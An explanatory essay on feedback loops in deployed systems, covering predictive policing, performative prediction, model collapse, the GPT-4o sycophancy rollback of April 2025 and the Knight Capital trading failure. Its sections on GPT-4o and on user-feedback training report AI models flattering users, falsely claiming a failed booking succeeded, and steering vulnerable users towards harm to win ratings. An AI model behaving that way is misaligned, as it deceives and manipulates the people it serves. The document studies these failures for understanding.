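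At the time of the November 2025 outage, Cloudflare updated the feature file every few minutes but released the bot model itself in fixed versions. On 31 August 2026, it announced in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* that the model now retrains continuously on live traffic. A staged rollout that checks only for crashes and server errors would miss a retrained model that runs without errors but mistakes people for bots, so Cloudflare would need to check the model's scores as well. It has some experience of this, as *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* describes a system that compares the model's scores with the scores the traffic should have received.

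## Systems retrained on the results of their own decisions: predictive policing

Cloudflare's bot model now retrains on live traffic, which creates a risk that checks for malformed files would not catch. In a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing, the data can be misleading even when every record is accurate.

### How a crime forecast works

PredPol, a product that the Los Angeles police and other American forces adopted, divides a city into small boxes and forecasts the rate of crime in each one. It uses only the type, place and time of earlier crimes. Its developers borrowed the method from the study of earthquakes. One earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while, and the developers assumed that a burglary does the same. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for a single box:

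expected crimes per day = μ + the sum, over all past crimes in the box, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since that crime)

Here μ is the box's background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. The software estimates all three from the records. For illustration, suppose a box has a background rate of 0.05 burglaries a day, with θ = 0.4 and ω = 0.1. A burglary today adds 0.04 to the rate, nearly doubling it, and a week later the addition has fallen to about 0.02. Each day, officers receive a map of the boxes with the highest rates, and the software uses the crimes they record there in later forecasts.

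The comparison with earthquakes fails because of how crimes are recorded. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes the explanation that "you have seismographs everywhere", so instruments detect an earthquake wherever it happens. Police records combine incidents that residents report with those that officers discover on patrol. A householder can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, but drug possession has no victim to call the police, so it often enters the records only when an officer finds it. PredPol therefore forecasts where the police will record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

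The feedback loop can occur without full automation. Officers decide whether to follow the map, but an officer who ignores it still discovers crime only in the places he or she visits.

### An urn with two kinds of ball

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, with *a* balls for district A and *b* balls for district B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to that ball's district, so the chance of a patrol in A is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The urn gains another ball for the patrolled district only if the officer finds a crime there. The district without a patrol that day cannot gain a ball.

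Here is one possible run, in which the officer has a 50% chance of finding a crime in either district.

| Day | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance of a patrol in A | Officer goes to | Crime found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 60% | A | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 67% | A | No |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 67% | A | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 71% | B | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 63% | A | Yes |

The sixth day starts with six balls for A and three for B. The districts have the same amount of crime, but A now has twice as many records and gets two thirds of the patrols.

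When crime rates are equal, A's share stays the same on average. From the starting position, the next discovery raises A's share to 4/6 with a probability of 60% or lowers it to 3/6 with a probability of 40%, which averages to 60%. But individual runs diverge, and each settles at its own share. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about urns to show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting balls. Starting from three balls for A and two for B, A ends up with less than half of the patrols in about 31% of runs and more than 90% in about 5%. Starting from 300 and 200, almost every run ends close to 60%. A police department with long records would thus keep roughly the imbalance it started with, and would never learn from its patrols that the two districts have equal crime rates.

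When crime rates differ, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all of the patrols. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If there are a balls for A and b balls for B, the chance that a new ball goes to B is 11b/(10a + 11b). When B has half of the balls, it gets 52.4% of the new ones, and when it has 90%, it gets 90.8%. B's share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the existing ones, so its share of the patrols grows toward 100%, whereas an allocation in proportion to crime would give it 52.4%.

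Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens in the limit with probability 1, but they don't show how long it takes. In the plain urn, the shift would be very slow. A rough calculation along the average path suggests that an urn with 100 balls for each district would need about 300,000 balls before B had twice as many as A. At one patrol a day, that would take about 8,000 years. The shift is faster when the crime rates differ more or when officers record more crimes a day. It is also faster when old records expire, because recent patrols then make up more of the urn.

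PredPol uses a limited window of recent data, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. They modeled two districts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past drug incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. The first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days it ended up receiving all of them.

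That simulation used only crimes that officers discovered. When residents' reports made up half of the weight, the patrols no longer all went to one district, but they still settled at the wrong share. For these crime rates, the equation that Ensign and colleagues derive gives about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%. They count this as a failure too, but an error of about three percentage points is much less serious than neglecting a district completely. The result assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere, which is generous.

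### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose recording a smaller share of the crimes found in a district the more often it is patrolled. After an officer finds a crime, their method draws a second ball from the urn and adds the crime only if that ball stands for the other district. If A gets 90% of the patrols, this rule discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. If every patrol has the same chance λ of finding a crime, A's daily chance of gaining a ball is 0.9 × λ × 0.1 and B's is 0.1 × λ × 0.9. These are equal, so the extra patrols in A no longer produce extra records. When crime rates differ, the urn settles at the true ratio between them. A department could also keep every record and divide its weight by the chance of a patrol, as statisticians do in surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others.

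The correction acts on the software's input data, so a department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years. Without the correction, the forecasts varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right share. The corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right share, though they were still noisy.

However, the correction works only if every district has some chance of a patrol. If a department always sends its officers to the 20 highest-ranked boxes, the chance of a patrol there is 100%, so the correction discards everything they find. Officers also find nothing in the other boxes, because they never patrol them. The department would have to send some patrols at random, which would use officers' time in places where it expects little crime. The correction also assumes that patrols are equally good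 at finding crime in both districts. If officers stop and search people more readily in A, they will still record too much crime there, and the correction will not remove the excess.

### Oakland in simulation, Los Angeles in the field

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used Oakland to test whether PredPol's algorithm would reproduce the bias in police records. They chose drug crime because a health survey could indicate what the police had missed. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics, then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each area. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but the police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

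Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records to find which places it would have targeted on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly the same in all three groups. The algorithm's choices did not affect the records, so this result involves no feedback. To add feedback, they increased the number of crimes observed in each targeted place by 20% and gave the algorithm the new figures. Its forecasts then became increasingly concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

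The 20% was an assumption, and no officer ever acted on these forecasts. The Markup (2021) points out that few independent researchers had tested real predictions, because the software's vendors had not released their raw data. Two common objections were that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that it used crime reports, not arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the Oakland data included incidents that did not lead to an arrest. She adds, correctly, that any police records will reflect uneven patrols or uneven reporting by residents. But only uneven patrols create the loop. If residents of one district rarely call the police, the forecasts will underestimate crime there from the start, but the algorithm will not necessarily widen the gap.

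*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a trial with real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm, so they had a stake in the results. The trial ran from November 2011 to January 2013 and covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Officers received a daily map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers did not know which had picked them.

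The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the comparison days, either overall (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this increase to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, because the number of arrests per crime was no higher in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. But that rate is based on recorded crime, so to the extent that extra patrols led officers to discover and record more crime, it would hide some of the patrols' effect on arrests.

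The trial is good evidence that, over several months, switching from analysts to the algorithm did not greatly change the racial composition of arrests. It does not show whether the arrests were fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, because the analysts' choices may have been biased too. It was also not a good test for a feedback loop. The algorithm forecast crimes reported mostly by the public, so what patrols found had little influence on it. Analyst days and algorithm days also alternated within the same divisions and added to the same records, so any bias that built up would probably have affected both maps.

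The two studies are therefore compatible. Lum and Isaac show what could happen if a department forecast crimes that officers mostly discover themselves, while Brantingham and colleagues show that one harmful effect did not appear when a department forecast crimes that victims report. Brantingham and colleagues also say there may be reason for pessimism if a department switches to using data on arrests or on crimes where officers have discretion.

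Replacing a predictive algorithm with a simpler method would not remove the feedback loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared predictive policing in Baltimore with "hot spots" policing, which uses simple statistics to find areas with a lot of recorded crime. Both developed bias through feedback. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions, the bias was towards too many patrols in white neighbourhoods, so its direction depends on a city's records.

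### When retraining settles down

Predictive policing mainly changes what the police record, while other forecasts change the outcome they are supposed to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call these forecasts performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

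One of Perdomo and colleagues' formulas shows what happens when the bank retrains its model. Suppose that 70% of a high-risk group would default if the forecast had no influence, and that higher interest adds one percentage point to this figure for every five points the forecast is above 50%. The bank first forecasts 70%, and 74% of the group default. It retrains and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the figures approach 75%, where the forecast matches the default rate it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that makes this forecast performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model.

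The forecast would then look excellent in the bank's records, although the bank's own interest rates cause five of those 75 percentage points. A stable model is also not always the most accurate. In this example, with a mirror-image low-risk group, a forecast of about 83% for the high-risk group has a smaller average squared error than the stable forecast, because it pushes defaults up to about 77% and outcomes further from an even split are easier to predict. An engineer who minimized only this error would choose the model that drives more of the high-risk group into default.

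Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated retraining will reach a stable model. It does so if ε < γ/β, where each letter measures one property:

- ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount.
- γ is how strongly the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and so how clearly the data favour one model over its neighbours.
- β is a limit on how abruptly the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change.

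Roughly, each new model must change the world less than the last one did. After one round of retraining, the distance between two different starting models is at most εβ/γ times what it was. When that factor is below 1, the steps get smaller and the model settles. In the loan example, the forecast starts five percentage points from the value where it settles, then is one point away, then 0.2.

If the world reacts too strongly to a system's predictions, retraining can make them switch back and forth forever. Suppose an app forecasts a traffic jam, so every driver avoids the road and it stays empty. The retrained app forecasts a clear road, so every driver takes it and there is a jam. Either forecast becomes wrong once drivers act on it.

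The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is no longer guaranteed to reach a stable model if any of the theorem's three assumptions fails. Large neural networks usually violate the curvature assumption, although a particular network may still reach one in practice. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one leads to a stable model in a wider range of cases.

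The theorem does not apply directly to the police urn, because it assumes that a given model always has the same effect on the data, whereas the urn's contents depend on every earlier patrol. But the urn illustrates why stability alone is not reassuring. Once all patrols go to district B, all new records come from B, and retraining changes nothing.

### Loops that reduce bias

Feedback can also correct errors. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by what the decision changes and links each type to a kind of bias. Representation bias means the data leave out part of the population. Historical bias means the data are accurate but reflect earlier unfair treatment. Measurement bias means a recorded figure, such as a credit score, is less reliable for some groups than for others.

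| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People whose accents a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it | Representation |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Historical |
| Feature | What the system observes about the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | Measurement |
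| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans | Representation |

Predictive policing is mainly a model loop, since crimes enter the data when officers go to the right district.

Pagan and colleagues simulated all five loops with a system that recommends content to 1,000 users in two groups. In the feature loop, both groups were equally interested in an item, but the system's initial data understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New observations gradually replaced the faulty data, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. The sampling loop increased bias. Users who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from the larger group. The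 second group, which had less interest in the item on average, shrank from 504 users to 89.

The feature loop reduced bias because Pagan and colleagues assumed that the new observations were accurate for both groups. A loop in a real system can correct an error if its decisions produce good evidence about the people it has misjudged. But a lender that turns down a reliable borrower gets no repayment record that could show the mistake.

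### What the next model learns

In medicine, a model that works well can distort the data used to train its replacement. Suppose it warns that a patient is likely to die, and doctors treat the patient in time. The hospital's records then show someone with dangerous symptoms who survived. A new model trained on many such records may underestimate how dangerous the symptoms are without treatment.

Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a simulation of this process by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, who used 130,000 critical care admissions at two American hospital systems. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. Specificity here is the share of surviving patients whom the model correctly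 leaves unflagged, so a loss means more false alarms. In the second scenario, the hospital first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury and later built one that predicted death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, even though it had never influenced anyone's care. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These figures depend on how the simulation represented doctors' responses and the benefits of treatment, so a hospital cannot use them to predict how much accuracy it will lose. They do show a problem with retraining on recent data, the usual response to drift, a change over time in the data or the world that makes a fitted model less accurate. Retraining often works. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months raised a standard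 accuracy measure from 0.875 to 0.893, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But that simulation tested forecasts against records from 2018 to 2023, so the forecasts could not have affected who was admitted. If a model's own success caused the drift, retraining can make it worse.

Vaid recommends that hospitals record which patients a prediction has affected. The police correction similarly needs a record of how likely each patrol was, but the medical problem is harder. Even when a hospital knows that a doctor acted on a warning, it does not know what would have happened otherwise, and it cannot ethically withhold treatment from other patients to find out.

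Generative models are part of a similar loop when developers train them on text or images that earlier models produced. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that doing this indiscriminately makes the rarest material in the original data, its "tails", disappear. Researchers call this model collapse. If a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, and a new model learns only from 1,000 sentences that the previous model wrote, there is about a 37% chance that the phrase will be missing, and later models then have no examples of it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. Researchers still disagree about how far this helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues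 in which collapse persists even when the two kinds of data are mixed, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train on generated data alone. But in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, remained stable when 90% of the data in each round was new and real. Developers who collect their training data from the web may not know how much of it is new and real.

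## A model tuned on user approval: GPT-4o, April 2025

Developers can also train a language model on how people react to its answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' ratings. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means affirming what a user believes or wants to hear, even when doing so is false or unwise.

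OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

### From release to rollback

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected a subtle change and did not announce it in advance. One user complained on the company's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a more worrying example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

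By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night, engineers tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some users may therefore have had the faulty version for about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI did not say how many used the updated model.

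Nobody has measured the harm either. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* points out that ChatGPT was already reinforcing some users' delusions before the update, and that the update made this worse. It is therefore hard to blame the update for what happened to any particular person.

### How a reward changes a model

OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned to predict text, then trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT.

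The weight given to each signal matters a great deal. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer explains the flaws, while a flattering one calls the plan brilliant and mentions the flaws in passing. The candid answer scores 0.8 on a quality signal and 0.5 on an approval signal, which predicts users' ratings. The flattering answer scores 0.7 on quality and 0.9 on approval.

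| Weight on quality | Weight on approval | Candid answer's score | Flattering answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The flattering answer ranks first once approval has more than 20% of the weight, even though the quality signal still scores the candid one higher. OpenAI describes something similar. It believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company has not published how it weighted the signals.

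Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how such scores change a model's behaviour. In an idealised form of the training, which rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the model originally gives the flattering answer 20% of the time, and β is 20. With 10% of the weight on approval, training reduces that to about 8%. With 30%, it raises it to about 40%. The size of the change also depends on how settled the model already is. If it had flattered only 1% of the time, the second kind of training would raise that to just under 3%.

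Developers use approval as a proxy for whether an answer helps the user, which they can't measure directly. Ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people rate an answer when they read it, so someone who asks about a business plan gives a rating long before finding out whether the business fails. A proxy is also less reliable in training than in ordinary measurement, because training favours whatever scores well, including answers that people like but that don't help them.

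### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI had tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide whether a model could launch measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users rather than responses to people seeking reassurance.

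The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The company looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the new model. This was weak evidence of quality, because the training had used the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably have done well in the test, and a larger trial would only have measured its popularity more precisely.

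Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective doubts outweighed good test results and happy users. It launched the update, and now says this was "the wrong call".

That judgement is easier to make in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't tell how strong a warning this was. OpenAI still should have trusted the numbers less, because none of them could have shown the problem the testers were struggling to describe.

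It is also unclear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI tests many changes separately and then combines them into one model. This update incorporated user feedback and fresher data and changed the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem. The company has not published a comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings.

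After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. In training, it planned to weight long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback. The sycophancy tests and the behavioural grounds for blocking a launch address the failure most directly, but they would still depend on someone recognising the next unwanted trait in time to write a test for it or object to it.

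### Experiments with user feedback

Meta tested similar training on real users and published the weights it gave each reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicted whether someone would add a heart to a chatbot's message, which users did for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained three versions of a Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varying only the weight on hearts. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

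| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows how a proxy fails. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, and the version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes did so turn after turn, to people who had not finished talking.

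Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra per million prompts. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many. The training also made the model more cheerful, but Han and colleagues did not test whether it agreed with users' mistakes more often.

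In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for worse behaviour. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but its booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Even when only 2% of them would reward it, the model learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

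Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and they showed none when 2% of users were vulnerable. This kind of harm is easy to miss in an average, because if a model always misleads 2% of its users and never the others, its overall rate of harmful answers rises by only two percentage points.

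These users were simulated. In the main experiment, the vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues got similar results without those descriptions. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation. There is no evidence that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people in this way.

### Is preference training the main cause?

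Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training with human preferences, and Shapira and colleagues found some support for this. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others.

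Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a different conclusion by testing three small open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Across the nine comparisons, preference training increased sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, reduced it in four and left it unchanged in one. Before that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after it. The earlier training on example answers, which used 7 to 43 times as many examples, seems to have mattered more. In one model, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

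The two results are compatible. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers the reward favours. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that other models wrote many of the example answers. Those models had been through preference training, so this training may have had some influence at the earlier stage. None of this rules out OpenAI's thumbs signal as a cause, because a model can be sycophantic before an update and become more so when the company changes the reward.

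### How sycophantic are models now?

The three models that Yang and colleagues tested were still very sycophantic in their final versions. They sided with the user's stated opinion 92% to 94% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Under pressure from the user, they abandoned correct answers to mathematical and medical questions in 43% to 68% of cases.

Commercial chatbots are sycophantic too. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published a study of 11 models in *Science* in March 2026. According to Lee's *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), people who read requests for advice endorsed the writer's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. Some news reports said "49% more often", which would be a much smaller gap. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of about 2,000 posts where most Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The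 Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Проучване* describes one such writer, who found no bin in a park and tied a bag of rubbish to a branch. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

The study included an experiment with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, they were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. If OpenAI's users reacted in the same way, ratings and usage figures would have rewarded the harmful behaviour.

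It is hard to tell whether the problem is getting better. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский reports Stanford research that found nearly half of the documented weaknesses of language models disappear, on average about 16 months after they are first described. Sycophancy was one of three weaknesses that had grown. Users' impressions differ. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter gave ChatGPT two opposite opinions about social media. Its opening words shifted towards each opinion, but it qualified both answers. The test covered only a handful of conversations, so it is weak evidence about the model in general.

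Sycophancy scores also depend on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that they change substantially when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion. Sycophancy may also be several traits. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study, presented in October 2026, in which researchers could turn flattery up or down inside a model without much affecting its tendency to agree with mistakes. A company that tests only for excessive praise could therefore miss a model that confirms a wrong diagnosis.

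### A bad decision or a system failure?

One view is that nothing malfunctioned in April 2025, and that OpenAI made a poor product decision and corrected it. The training raised the scores it was meant to raise, and managers chose to launch after hearing some doubts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* blames lapses in quality control, and OpenAI itself called the decision "the wrong call". People were also part of the feedback loop, since ratings could affect the public model only when the company trained and released a new version. Perrow would probably not call this a normal accident, because he excludes failures of management.

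But a bad decision explains only why the fault reached users. OpenAI's update changed every conversation with the model at once, which made this a correlated failure. When one human adviser starts to flatter clients, other advisers don't change, and a client can get a second opinion. No one reviewed the model's individual answers, and a user who received false praise saw no error message. Willison (2025), who writes about software, compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on an outage, "except here the incident in question was an AI personality bug". The failure also fits Leveson's account of accidents, because changes that had looked beneficial individually combined to produce a result that nobody wanted.

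The episode was therefore both, and the two descriptions suggest different remedies. Managers who trusted their testers more could have stopped this launch. A staged rollout could limit the next mistake, but only if the company measures the right thing at each stage, because the results of the small trial in April were all encouraging. Central control at least helped with the repair, since OpenAI could change the instructions for every conversation in one night and restored the old model in about a day.

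## Automated trading: Knight Capital in 2012 and the Flash Crash of 2010

OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its faulty model. Trading programs can do lasting damage much faster, because they place thousands of orders a minute without anyone approving them. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million after one of its servers ran the wrong code. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in just over half an hour, although every program involved seems to have followed its instructions.

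### The server that missed an update

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, published its findings about what happened at Knight in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders, split them into smaller "child" orders where necessary, and sent those to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part.

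The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The programmers also reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag was a yes-or-no marker on an order, and "yes" would now switch on the new code.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier step in the router and did not test Power Peg again. With the counter moved, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

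Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. Staging the rollout gave little protection because the stock exchange's programme had not started, so customers were not yet sending the orders that would have revealed the mistake.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. Nobody acted on the warning before the market opened at 9:30.

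Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. From 212 parent orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

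Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse, because orders with the flag kept arriving and now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

### What 45 minutes cost

Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses $440 million, the estimate Knight announced the day after the error, which gives an average of $9.8 million a minute. The final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions.

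In the earlier formula r × c × T, Knight made about 89,000 wrong trades a minute (r), lost about $115 on each on average (c), and took 45 minutes to stop the errors (T). A single $115 loss would hardly matter to a firm of that size. The SEC observed that speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Knight could have made T much shorter. Many of the unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the router. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they had come from because the account held positions from several sources. Their monitoring program also did not show the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. A program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have detected the error almost immediately.

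Knight had missed an earlier chance to find this weakness. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send large numbers of wrong orders.

In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million, an amount it had lost in about 70 seconds, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

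### From a fault to a loss

Srivastava and Sah split the expected loss from an automated decision into three parts:

expected loss = chance of a fault × chance that the fault becomes harm at automation level A × average loss when it does

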